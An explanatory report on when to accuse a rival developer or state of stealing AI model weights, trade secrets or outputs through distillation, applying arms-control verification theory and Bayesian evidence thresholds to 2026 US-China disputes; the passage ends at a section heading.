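# False accusations of AI model theft when verification is weak

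## What a charge of AI model theft alleges

A charge of AI model theft is a claim that one developer got its AI model, or an important part of it, by taking something from another developer without permission. It usually starts when a rival releases a model that reasons, writes code and makes mistakes much as a company's own model does, perhaps months sooner than anyone expected. The company or its government then has to decide, often before there is much evidence, whether to accuse the rival of theft. Staying silent lets a real thief keep the gains, but a mistaken charge harms an innocent developer and can damage agreements between governments that back the two companies.

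### What there is to steal

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Engineers produce them with a training program that shows the model huge amounts of text, compares its guesses about what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make later guesses slightly better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty that would restrict AI development, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the chips, electricity, staff and failed attempts that went into making it.

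Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access, so customers send in requests and see only the answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence. These models are called open-weight, and The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) lists the Chinese models DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 and the American models gpt-oss and Gemma 4 as examples. A developer who builds on an open-weight model has derived its model from someone else's, but has done nothing wrong if it kept to the licence.

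Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the word's meaning has widened over time. In the original technique, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer, not only from the correct answer. Developers now also use the word for sending a strong model many prompts and training on the replies, for training on its written-out reasoning when they can get it, and for having it grade the student's attempts. All of these practices are common. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), a complaint about rivals, acknowledges that companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Elon Musk, testifying in Musk v. Altman, admitted that xAI had done some distilling of OpenAI's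 models and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

### Three acts that people call theft

The clearest case is copying the model's weights. A hacker breaks into the developer's servers, or an employee with access copies the file. The thief then has the entire model and can run it the same day, remove its safeguards, or train it further.

Another form of theft is taking trade secrets, the unpublished know-how behind the weights, such as which data the developer used and how it cleaned them. The secrets also include the model's architecture, the algorithms that adjust the weights, and the settings for those algorithms, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups together as "code". An employee who changes jobs can carry much of this in memory. The new employer still has to train its own model, which will have different weights and may not behave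 especially like the victim's.

Another charge is distillation against a provider's terms. A developer trains a model on the provider's outputs, sometimes through false accounts, even though the provider forbids customers to train competing models on them or refuses to serve the developer's country. The developer never sees the weights and ends up with an imitation. In an April 2026 memo attacking the practice, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

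Which of these would a promise between governments rule out? A no-theft pledge is a commitment between states not to steal each other's commercial AI technology or knowingly support its theft. Stealing a company's weights to compete with it plainly breaks such a promise, and so does stealing its trade secrets. (Taking the same files for military reasons might not. The 2015 US-China commitment on commercial hacking left national-security spying alone, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes, and an advanced AI model is of interest to both businesses and armies.)

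Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. Members of the US Congress have proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act aimed at "improper query-and-copy techniques," as quoted by The Next Web, while Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft because the distiller does not break into any system. If two governments signed an agreement against model theft that did not say whether distillation counts, one could report a violation and the other could deny it, both truthfully.

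As of early December 2026, a no-theft pledge for AI is only a proposal, and no two states have signed one. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement deals with theft. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the two governments define red lines on several AI dangers, including model theft. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks.

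### What an accuser must show

To accuse a state of breaking such a pledge, the accuser has to establish derivation, lack of permission and state responsibility.

Derivation means that the suspect model comes from the victim's weights, secrets or outputs, rather than having reached the same abilities independently.

Lack of permission is separate from derivation, because many models are legitimately derived from others. The suspect may have started from an open-weight release, had a contract that allowed the use, or trained on public web pages where other people had posted the victim's outputs. In the last case, the suspect's model derives partly from the victim's, but it is hard to say that the suspect stole anything.

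State responsibility means that the government that made the promise either carried out the theft or knowingly supported it. The location of a company's headquarters does not establish this. A government might have ordered the theft, paid for it, learned of it later and protected the thief, or known nothing. The pledge as defined above clearly forbids ordering or paying for the theft. Whether it forbids protecting the thief afterward is arguable, and a government that knew nothing has not broken it.

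The accusations that Americans made against Chinese developers in 2026 differ on whom they accuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named three Chinese companies. Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China," according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, accuses Beijing of a campaign to steal American AI technology in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, and counts the smuggling of AI chips as part of it. All three accusations include distillation, but only McGuire's would mean that a state had broken its word. It needs evidence about the Chinese government that a complaint against a company does not, but McGuire states the government's role as fact without arguing for it.

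Each uncertain requirement also lowers the chance that the whole charge is true. Suppose an accuser is 90% sure that a company's model derives from its own, 90% sure that, if so, the company had no permission, and 60% sure that, if both are true, the government was behind it. The accuser should then be 81% sure of its case against the company (0.9 × 0.9) but only about 49% sure of its case against the government (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6).

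### The evidence and what it can support

Traces of an intrusion, such as odd logins, malicious software or a large transfer of data out of the building at night, are the classic evidence in hacking cases. They are good evidence that someone got in without permission, and the intruder's tools and servers sometimes link the break-in to a known group and, through it, to a government. These traces are much weaker evidence that a suspect model was derived from the stolen one, since the thief may never have used the file and the suspect model may have nothing to do with the break-in. An insider with a valid password may leave hardly any trace.

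Account records are the equivalent for distillation. A provider can see who sent which requests, when, from which internet addresses and on whose payment card. Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence in its complaint, reporting that it had traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, matched request data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. If the matches are sound, they identify the company and show that it broke the terms. They don't fully establish derivation, because the records show only that a lab collected outputs. The accuser has to infer that the outputs went into a particular model and made a difference to it. The records are not evidence of state responsibility unless an account is traced to a government office. A provider also has no such records when a developer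 downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines.

A human source, such as an employee who talks or an agent inside the rival company, can in principle give evidence on every part of the charge, including where the weights came from, whether anyone had permission to take them, and who gave the order. Often no other evidence of state responsibility is as direct. But outsiders can rarely check the story. The source may have a grudge, want money, or be repeating office gossip, and a government that publishes enough detail to convince others risks exposing the source.

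Suspicion begins with a resemblance between the models. The accuser may notice it informally, as when a rival's model uses the same odd phrases or gives its name as the victim's. The accuser may also run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. If the suspect's weights are public, the accuser can compare them directly with its own, but if they are secret, it can compare only the models' answers. Resemblance is evidence of derivation but not of theft, because a lawful copy of an open-weight model would also match it perfectly. Resemblance can also arise without derivation through independent convergence, in which separately built models become alike because they share data, methods or goals.

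An accuser normally has to connect different kinds of evidence, and may not be able to. For example, a company might suffer a real intrusion in March and discover a suspiciously similar model in September, but have no solid evidence linking the two.

### Why verification is weak

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party to an agreement more confidence that the other is complying, typically by detecting violations. The report assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to get around them. Arms control had an advantage because missile silos are large and stay in place, so two governments can count them in satellite photographs.

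The theft of an AI model gives an inspector much less evidence than the theft of a warhead, partly because copying leaves the original in place. An inventory count would reveal a missing warhead, but a developer whose weights have been copied may not notice for months, if ever.

Training also happens in private. Outsiders see at most the finished model, and often only its answers. The suspect holds the training records and can change them. The suspect can also keep training a stolen model, which alters its weights and makes it resemble the original less.

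Tracking physical equipment, which other proposed AI agreements rely on, does not help much either. The treaty proposal mentioned above would verify its limits by tracking AI chips, which makes sense for a rule about how much computing a country may use. But a rule against theft concerns where a model's weights came from. From outside, a data centre running a stolen model looks the same as one running a model obtained legitimately, and a training run on distilled outputs looks like any other.

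Inspecting the suspect's laboratory could in principle settle much of the dispute, but it would mean showing a competitor's representatives the training data, code and perhaps weights that a no-theft pledge exists to protect. An innocent developer has nearly as strong a reason to refuse as a guilty one, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

A victim can partly verify theft because it controls its own servers and can monitor them. Anthropic got its account records this way, and a distiller who needs millions of answers has to keep coming back for them. McGuire's claim that any US-China agreement on AI safety would be "impossible to verify" is therefore too strong for theft. But the victim cannot watch the suspect train its model or see any orders a government might give.

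When verification is weak, an accuser can fail in two ways. A missed violation is a real theft that nobody detects, or that the victim detects and decides not to charge. A false accusation is a charge of theft against a party that did not commit it. That party may be an honest developer whose model merely looks stolen, but a false accusation can also follow a real violation. If a company distills a rival's model on its own initiative and the victim's government blames the company's government, the company's government is falsely accused even though the distillation took place. If someone stole the weights but the accuser names the wrong company, the accuser makes both errors at once, because the thief goes uncharged and an innocent developer is blamed.

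## How to set the evidence threshold

An accuser can accuse an innocent party or fail to accuse a guilty one, so it needs an evidence threshold, the probability of guilt above which it will make an accusation. Arms control researchers worked out how to set such a threshold around 1990, after a decade in which the United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of breaking treaties. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI model theft, because it requires only an accuser, a suspect and imperfect evidence.

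### What the two errors cost

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, starts from four outcomes. The accuser may charge a violator, charge an innocent party, stay silent about a violator, or stay silent about an innocent party. Call the accuser's values for these outcomes V1, V2, V3 and V4, in that order, and let P be the probability that the suspect is guilty. Accusing is the better choice when its average value is higher:

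P × V1 + (1 − P) × V2 > P × V3 + (1 − P) × V4

Only the differences matter. Let M, the cost of a missed violation, be V1 − V3: how much worse off the accuser is if it stays silent about a real thief than if it makes the charge. Let F, the cost of a false accusation, be V4 − V2: how much worse off it is if it charges an innocent party than if it leaves that party alone. The inequality then becomes P × M > (1 − P) × F, and the accuser should speak when

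P > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed theft, the threshold for making an accusation is a 50% probability of theft. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives the same 90% figure for a criminal court that considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

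M measures only the damage that a charge would undo or prevent, for instance by getting the stolen model withdrawn from sale. This may be much less than the damage the theft did. If the thief already has the weights and an accusation would change nothing, M is close to zero, however valuable the weights were. F covers everything the accuser loses by charging the wrong party, including its credibility in later accusations and any damage to the pledge.

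The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, the harm of a false accusation, to M, the harm of a missed theft, so a grave charge does not automatically need stronger proof than a minor one. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, a study of how courts should set their standards, points out that high stakes make it worse to let the guilty go as well as worse to condemn the innocent. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same.

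Two governments with identical evidence can therefore disagree about whether to accuse. O'Neill notes that a government will accuse more readily if it sees little benefit in a treaty and great danger in violations. Disputes over proof may really be about these judgments. According to the preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985), disagreements about verifying arms control "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all."

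The numbers of false accusations and missed thefts depend on which cases come up as well as on the threshold. If every suspect were either 99% or 1% likely to be guilty, thresholds of 20% and 80% would lead to exactly the same accusations. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, and many readers infer that jurors must be 91% certain (10/11). *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) disputes that inference for this reason.

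### From a test result to a probability of guilt

A provenance test does not supply P. At best, its makers know how often it flags stolen models and how often it flags models that someone built independently. To get from there to P, the accuser also needs a prior, the probability of guilt before it considers the evidence in hand. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9:

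odds of guilt after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of guilt before it

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if it is innocent.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's model is a copy of its own, and it has a test that flags 90% of stolen models and 5% of independent ones. If the test flags the rival's model, the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability that the model is a copy.

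If a missed violation would harm a company four times as much as a false accusation, its threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and it should make the accusation when the probability of a violation is above that. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and below that the company should stay quiet or keep investigating.

The probability that a flagged model is stolen depends on the prior as well as on how often the test wrongly flags independent models. Ignoring the prior and concluding from a 5% false positive rate that a flagged model is 95% likely to be stolen is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The mistake is to treat the chance that an independent model is flagged as the chance that a flagged model is independent. Here it would lead the cautious company to conclude wrongly that the evidence had passed its 80% threshold.

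The prior can matter as much as the harm a wrong decision would do. If the company had started with a 20% probability of theft, the same flag would have raised it to 82%, enough even for a cautious accuser. From 1%, the flag would have raised it to only 15%, too little even for an aggressive accuser. O'Neill makes this point about Cold War analysts. It is consistent for an analyst who has always believed that the other side wants to keep its treaties to ask for a lot of evidence of cheating, and for one who distrusts the other side to ask for little.

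More evidence helps only if it adds new information. If a separate test with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were unrelated to the earlier test's, the odds would rise to 36 to 1, or 97%. But two tests that compare the same models' answers will probably share many of their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem in the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a mustache and a yellow convertible, and calculated a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted the couple, but the Supreme Court of California later reversed the verdict, partly because men with beards often have mustaches, so the frequencies should not have been multiplied as if the features were unrelated.

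### Testing everyone and testing a suspect

A low prior probability of theft does the most harm when an accuser tests many models at once. If 200 models are on the market and 10 of them are stolen, the test above flags, on average, 9 of the stolen models and 9.5 of the 190 independent ones. A flagged model is therefore slightly more likely to be independent than stolen, even though the test is right about 95% of the time.

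The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the US government's use of lie detectors to look for spies in its weapons laboratories. One example assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than any real polygraph. A cut-off that catches 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter cut-off flags only 39 loyal employees but catches only 2 of the spies.

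The same instrument does much better on people whom investigators already suspect. In another of the council's examples, a flagged person has an 81% chance of being deceptive if half of those tested are guilty, but a 0.4% chance if one in a thousand is. The rarity of guilt mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of cut-off. The council advised agencies, if they screened at all, to treat a flag from mass screening as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. A company that runs a provenance test on every new model is in much the same position as those agencies. If it tests one model because its security team found an intruder, it can start from a higher prior probability of theft.

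The prior probability of theft is hard to set because nobody has a count of stolen models, and the figure depends on whether the accuser groups the suspect with all new models, all models from one country or all models that improved suddenly. The accuser can still work backwards from the threshold. With a likelihood ratio of 18 and a threshold of 80%, an accusation makes sense only if the prior was above about 18%, and the accuser can ask whether it could defend a prior that high to an outsider.

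Some legal scholars object that a high probability of guilt isn't enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and nobody knows which one took no part. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people balk at convicting one on that basis. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) still defends the cost-based approach for courts. The objection has force against anyone who would accuse a laboratory mainly because other developers in its country steal. A general suspicion of a country's developers applies equally to the honest ones, and an accuser who relies on it has little evidence to offer a third party who doesn't share it.

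### Every part of the charge has to be true

The 67% above covers only derivation. To accuse a state, the accuser must also multiply by its confidence that permission was lacking and that the state was responsible. If its figures for the three parts are 80%, 80% and 70%, it is 64% sure of its case against the company but only about 45% sure of its case against the government (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so it should accuse the company but not the government.

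An accuser who compared each of the charge's three parts with the threshold separately would miss that the charge as a whole falls short, because each part passes easily. To be 80% sure of a charge with three independent, equally doubtful parts, the accuser needs to be about 93% sure of each.

Multiplying the probabilities of an accusation's parts works only if each estimate assumes that the earlier parts are true. If the accuser judged each part on its own, the product could be much too high or much too low. With separate estimates of 80%, 80% and 70%, the chance that all three parts are true could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It would be near the top of that range if all the evidence came from one informant inside the rival company, because the parts would then tend to be true or false together, depending on whether the informant was honest.

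### Hits against false alarms

Evidence usually varies in strength. A provenance test may produce a similarity score, and the accuser decides how high the score must be to flag a model. A lower threshold catches more thieves but also flags more innocent developers.

O'Neill draws this trade-off as a curve. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, the chance of accusing an innocent party, and the vertical axis shows the hit rate, the chance of accusing a guilty one. Each cut-off gives one point. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the accuser never accuses anyone, to the top right, where it accuses everyone. A worthless test gives the diagonal between those corners, since it flags the innocent as often as the guilty. A useful test has a curve above the diagonal, and a perfect one would pass through the top left corner, with every thief caught and no false alarms. The council's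 two polygraph cut-offs are points on one such curve. One gives 80% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other gives 20% hits and about 0.4% false alarms.

The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of evidence that only just reaches the cut-off there. It is steep at the bottom left, where the accuser acts only on very strong evidence, and flattens toward the right. The best point for a given accuser is where the slope equals

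(F / M) × (1 − prior) / prior

Evidence of exactly that strength brings P to F/(F + M), so this is the threshold formula written in terms of the evidence. For the company with a 10% prior, the required likelihood ratio is 2.25 if a missed violation is four times as harmful as a false accusation, and 36 if the reverse is true. Its test has a ratio of 18, which is enough in the first case but not the second, so the answer depended on the relative harm of the two errors.

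The curve also shows why a detection rate alone can't measure the quality of a system. O'Neill gives the example of the scale that US intelligence agencies used in 1979, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown described it to the Senate. Verification counted as "high confidence" if it could detect violations with a probability of 90% to 100%. An agency could reach 100% by always declaring a violation, but the treaty would collapse. Similarly, customers can't judge a test advertised as catching 95% of copied models unless they also know how many independent models it flags. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because the strict polygraph cut-off above classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses most of the spies.

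A test whose curve lies entirely above another's is better for every user. When the curves cross, the choice depends on the user. O'Neill calls a system "sluggish" if it rarely raises an alarm but is highly credible when it does, and "hair-trigger" if it performs well only when its user is willing to accuse often. A seismic network that reports possible nuclear tests becomes more sluggish if inspectors must drill for radioactivity before anyone makes a charge. Checking every similarity flag against account records would likewise make detection of AI model theft more sluggish, which would suit an accuser with a high F.

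### How the suspect responds

The analysis so far treats the thief's conduct as fixed, but a developer or government deciding whether to steal will consider how likely it is to be accused, both if it steals and if it doesn't.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, works out when a would-be violator prefers to comply. In the paper, the suspect most prefers to violate without being challenged, then to comply without being challenged, then to violate and be challenged, and least of all to comply and be challenged. A challenged violator does better than a challenged complier because it keeps some of what it gained. This ranking fits model theft well because an accused thief still has the weights.

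Write AV, AC, CV and CC for the values of these four outcomes to the suspect, in that order, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The suspect complies when

(1 − f) × AC + f × CC > h × CV + (1 − h) × AV

Suppose stealing is worth 10 to a party that isn't accused and 2 to one that is, while complying is worth 6 to a party that isn't accused and 0 to one that is. If f is the probability that a compliant party is accused and h is the probability that a thief is accused, then complying is worth 6 − 6f on average and stealing is worth 10 − 8h. Deterrence therefore requires h to be greater than 0.5 + 0.75f.

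A system that catches 60% of thieves and charges 10% of innocent parties deters this suspect, because honesty is worth 5.4 and theft 5.2. If the accuser loosens its cut-off so that it catches 70% of thieves but also charges 30% of innocent parties, the suspect steals, because honesty is now worth 4.2 and theft 4.4. The extra hits lower the value of theft by 0.8, but the extra false alarms lower the value of honesty by 1.2. If the accuser charges everyone, honesty is worth 0 and theft 2.

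False accusations therefore weaken deterrence, apart from any injustice to the accused. Deterrence depends on how much worse the accuser treats thieves than everyone else. In this example, once the false alarm rate exceeds two thirds, even detecting every theft does not deter potential thieves.

Harsher penalties can partly make up for this. If every accused party, guilty or not, lost one more point, the 70% and 30% system would deter theft after all, with honesty worth 3.9 and theft 3.7. A heavier penalty helps as long as thieves are more likely to face it than innocent parties. But it also harms the victim of a false accusation more. If the accuser cares about that harm or fears retaliation, F rises, and so does the accuser's threshold.

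Weissenberger points out that once the system has deterred the suspect, any further accusations would be false, so the accuser would rather stop making them. If the suspect expects that, deterrence fails. Weissenberger assumes that the accuser must follow through on the threshold it has chosen. That may be unrealistic for governments, whose officials can always find reasons to drop a particular case.

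The accuser may not know what sort of suspect it faces. Weissenberger distinguishes suspects who can be deterred from violators, who will cheat whatever happens, and compliers, who never would. If the suspect is likely enough to be deterrable, the accuser should set the threshold based on how it would affect the suspect's behaviour. If not, it should treat the suspect's conduct as fixed and weigh the harm of each possible error by its probability, as the F/(F + M) rule does.

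Sometimes the accuser does better not to test at all. Suppose it is sure that its partner is either deterrable or a complier. Testing prevents violations by a deterrable partner but occasionally leads to false accusations. If a false accusation does half as much harm as an unchallenged violation, and the system has a 10% false alarm rate, testing is worthwhile only when the chance that the partner is deterrable exceeds 5% (0.5 × 0.1). Even below 5%, a very strict cut-off is usually better than never accusing, unless charging a real thief recovers nothing.

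### Why a better test can leave the accuser less sure

O'Neill's main result is that a better verification system can produce more ambiguous evidence, so minimizing ambiguity is the wrong goal. Eugene Rostow, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set out that goal in 1981 when he said that the government would seek verification provisions that kept ambiguous situations to a minimum.

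In O'Neill's model, an inspected party decides whether to cheat based on how much it would gain, and an observer sees the evidence and decides whether to accuse. The observer does not know how strongly the inspected party is tempted. O'Neill looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own, and compares two indicators that give only a "guilty" or "innocent" result.

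| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a violator | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of flagging an innocent party | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the inspected party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of guilt after a flag | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt without a flag | 50% | 3% |
| Expected benefit to the observer | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The improved indicator has lower error rates of both kinds, and the observer benefits from having it. But a flag from it leaves the observer completely undecided about whether the inspected party cheated, while a flag from the poorer indicator left the observer 63% sure that it had. This is because the inspected party knows the indicator has improved and cheats much less, which lowers the prior probability of cheating and makes a flag more likely to be an error.

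The two errors are equally bad in this example, so the observer should accuse when it thinks cheating is more than 50% likely. If it accused after every flag, nobody would cheat and every flag would be false, but if it never accused, cheating would be worthwhile. The two sides settle where a flag leaves the observer exactly at its 50% threshold, and it accuses after about 62% of flags.

This depends on the other side knowing about the improvement. If the observer introduced the better indicator in secret, cheating would stay at 53% and a flagged party would be guilty with a probability of about 90%. A company that keeps its provenance test secret, perhaps to stop thieves from learning to evade it, gets clearer evidence but deters less theft. If it publishes the test, its flags will probably be less conclusive than the error rates alone would imply.

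O'Neill applies the same logic to making violations harder. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators thought a test unlikely because the sea there was so rough, but might a country hiding a test not choose exactly such a place? In his model, the deterrent effect of the cost wins. When cheating becomes more expensive, the other side cheats less and the observer should ask for more evidence. So a developer that greatly improves the security of its servers should need more convincing afterward that a lookalike model is stolen. (It may still be right to suspect theft if it finds signs of a break-in.)

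A better test can lead to more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved indicator cuts the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% but raises the hit rate only from 44% to 46%. The observer becomes more cautious to take advantage of the low false-alarm rate, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new system because the observer makes false accusations much less often.

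O'Neill worried that opponents of arms control would demand unambiguous evidence as a way to block worthwhile agreements. An essay on AI agreements in War on the Rocks describes a similar trap. More intrusive monitoring exposes valuable secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can cite to demand still more monitoring.

An earlier model has a related paradox. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that the better a verification technology is, the less often a party will use it. O'Neill classes Wittman's evidence as a single reading of guilty or innocent, whereas O'Neill's own model allows for degrees of evidence and Weissenberger's lets the accuser move its cut-off along a curve. Wittman differs from both in asking how often to use the technology. Inspection games commonly give his answer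 because a better test can deter theft with fewer inspections. If a 45% chance of detection is enough to deter a thief, an inspector whose test catches half of all thieves must use it 90% of the time, while one whose test catches nine in ten need use it only half the time. This matters little for a cheap automated test, and more for a visit to a rival's laboratory, which burdens both sides each time.

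Kaplow, writing about courts, argues that the best evidence threshold depends on how many harmful acts it deters and how many harmless ones it discourages. A rule such as "accuse when theft is more than 80% likely" ignores these effects because it treats developers' behavior as fixed. If doubtful accusations are common, an honest developer may avoid building on open-weight models or doing lawful distillation, and a count of false accusations would not include that loss.

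Raising the evidence threshold does not reliably protect the innocent. When the discovery of a harmful act, such as a break-in, triggers an investigation, a stricter standard can let more thefts happen, and each theft starts another investigation that may blame the wrong company. Suppose ten thefts a year lead to ten investigations, one of which blames an innocent company. If a stricter standard halves the error rate from 10% to 5% but thefts rise to thirty a year, the expected number of false accusations rises from 1 to 1.5 a year.

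## The case for accusing on incomplete evidence

An accuser who thinks a missed theft does much more harm than a false accusation should be ready to accuse on fairly weak evidence. Many US officials, members of Congress and analysts took roughly this view of Chinese AI developers in 2026, although they talked more about urgency and penalties than probabilities. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that China was running an "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI capabilities, and asked Congress to act decisively.

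### The price of waiting

The chairmen of two House committees argue for acting quickly in a joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment endangered American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen describe a similar pattern with Chinese drones and conclude, "In each case, the warning came early. The response came far too late." They expect AI to be worse because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from, which makes the copies much harder to trace than a radio on a cell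 tower.

Waiting does even more harm to the victim of a theft. The victim can't get its weights back, and once a thief publishes them, anyone can download them. If gathering proof takes a year, the thief has had a year's use of the model, which may be most of the model's useful life.

This shows that theft does great harm, but the threshold for accusing depends on how much of that harm an accusation would prevent. An accusation does not recover the weights, but it may discourage the next theft. It may also persuade companies not to build on the suspect model, which is a reason to accuse early or not at all. The Huawei comparison is weaker support for accusing than it seems, because American carriers could stop buying Huawei's equipment without anyone showing that Huawei had stolen it. The chairmen's worries about hidden behavior in Chinese models and dependence on them would be just as serious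 if the models had all been developed without theft.

The harm from a missed violation also depends on what the thief took. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire also says that distillation replaces only part of the training process. But he worries that American companies will not be able to justify spending billions of dollars on new models if Chinese companies can "just copy them for free." This threat to investment grows with every copy that goes unpunished, so it is a better argument for a low threshold for accusation than the damage from any single case.

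### Evidence the accuser can't publish

The best evidence of theft is often secret. If an agency learned of a theft from an employee of the rival company or from a tapped line, publishing enough to satisfy a court would reveal the source. The rival could then have the employee arrested or stop using the line, and the agency would not learn of the next theft. This matters most for claims that a government was involved, because there is seldom any other direct evidence for them. The House chairmen relied partly on classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex.

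A government may be 90% sure of a charge that a newspaper reader would put at 50%. It should use its own estimate to decide whether to accuse, but much of what it hopes to gain depends on other people's estimates, because allies won't join sanctions and customers won't drop a model over a charge they don't believe. Outsiders also can't tell a government with a conclusive intercept from one with a hunch, since both would say that the proof is classified. Showing allies the evidence in confidence partly solves this problem.

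In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness." Even if we trusted the agencies completely, this would not settle whether the government had broken a no-theft pledge, because such a pledge forbids knowingly supporting theft, not merely being aware of it.

### Denial is free

A guilty party can always deny the charge and ask for more proof. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper on arms control, complained that evidence of Soviet violations was usually sketchy and that analysts hesitated to call anything a violation without "categorical proof," which satellites were unlikely to supply. In Dewey's account, Moscow kept the military gains and paid almost no penalty. (The Soviet Union did deny some violations that later proved real.)

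Innocent and guilty parties both deny charges, so a denial should hardly change the accuser's estimate of the likelihood of guilt in either direction. An accuser who waits for the suspect to run out of objections may wait indefinitely, so it makes sense to decide before a case comes up how much evidence an accusation requires, though this doesn't justify setting a low threshold.

### What the accusers accept as proof

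In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft." According to Fedasiuk, he said that the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into its model's outputs. If Bessent meant the word in that sense, the watermarks are good evidence that the Chinese models were derived from U.S. ones, though a developer could also pick up the pattern by training on web pages where other people had posted the outputs.

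McGuire relies on accusations by the three leading American laboratories and the White House, and on similarities between Chinese and American models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, often identifies itself as Claude, and McGuire sees "significant linguistic similarities" with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The White House may have drawn on the laboratories' records, so its accusation may not be independent of theirs. But McGuire's recommendation, to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, barely depends on this evidence. He had already argued for tighter export controls before the Beijing summit, mainly to widen the American lead.

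In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked Congress to have agencies treat model extraction as industrial espionage. In a part of its report called "What China Must Steal," the committee acknowledges using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct existing law does not always clearly cover. The broader definition makes the charge easier to prove, but readers who don't know about it will think the committee has shown more than it has.

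Hansen (2026) goes further in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an article in a student magazine, and asks for sanctions on Chinese laboratories "implicated in model distillation," which is a very low standard. Fedasiuk would sanction only industrial-scale fraud, not distillation itself. Fraud is easier to prove because the victim's account records can establish it without evidence of what went into a training run, though those records don't show the Chinese government's role.

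### What silence teaches

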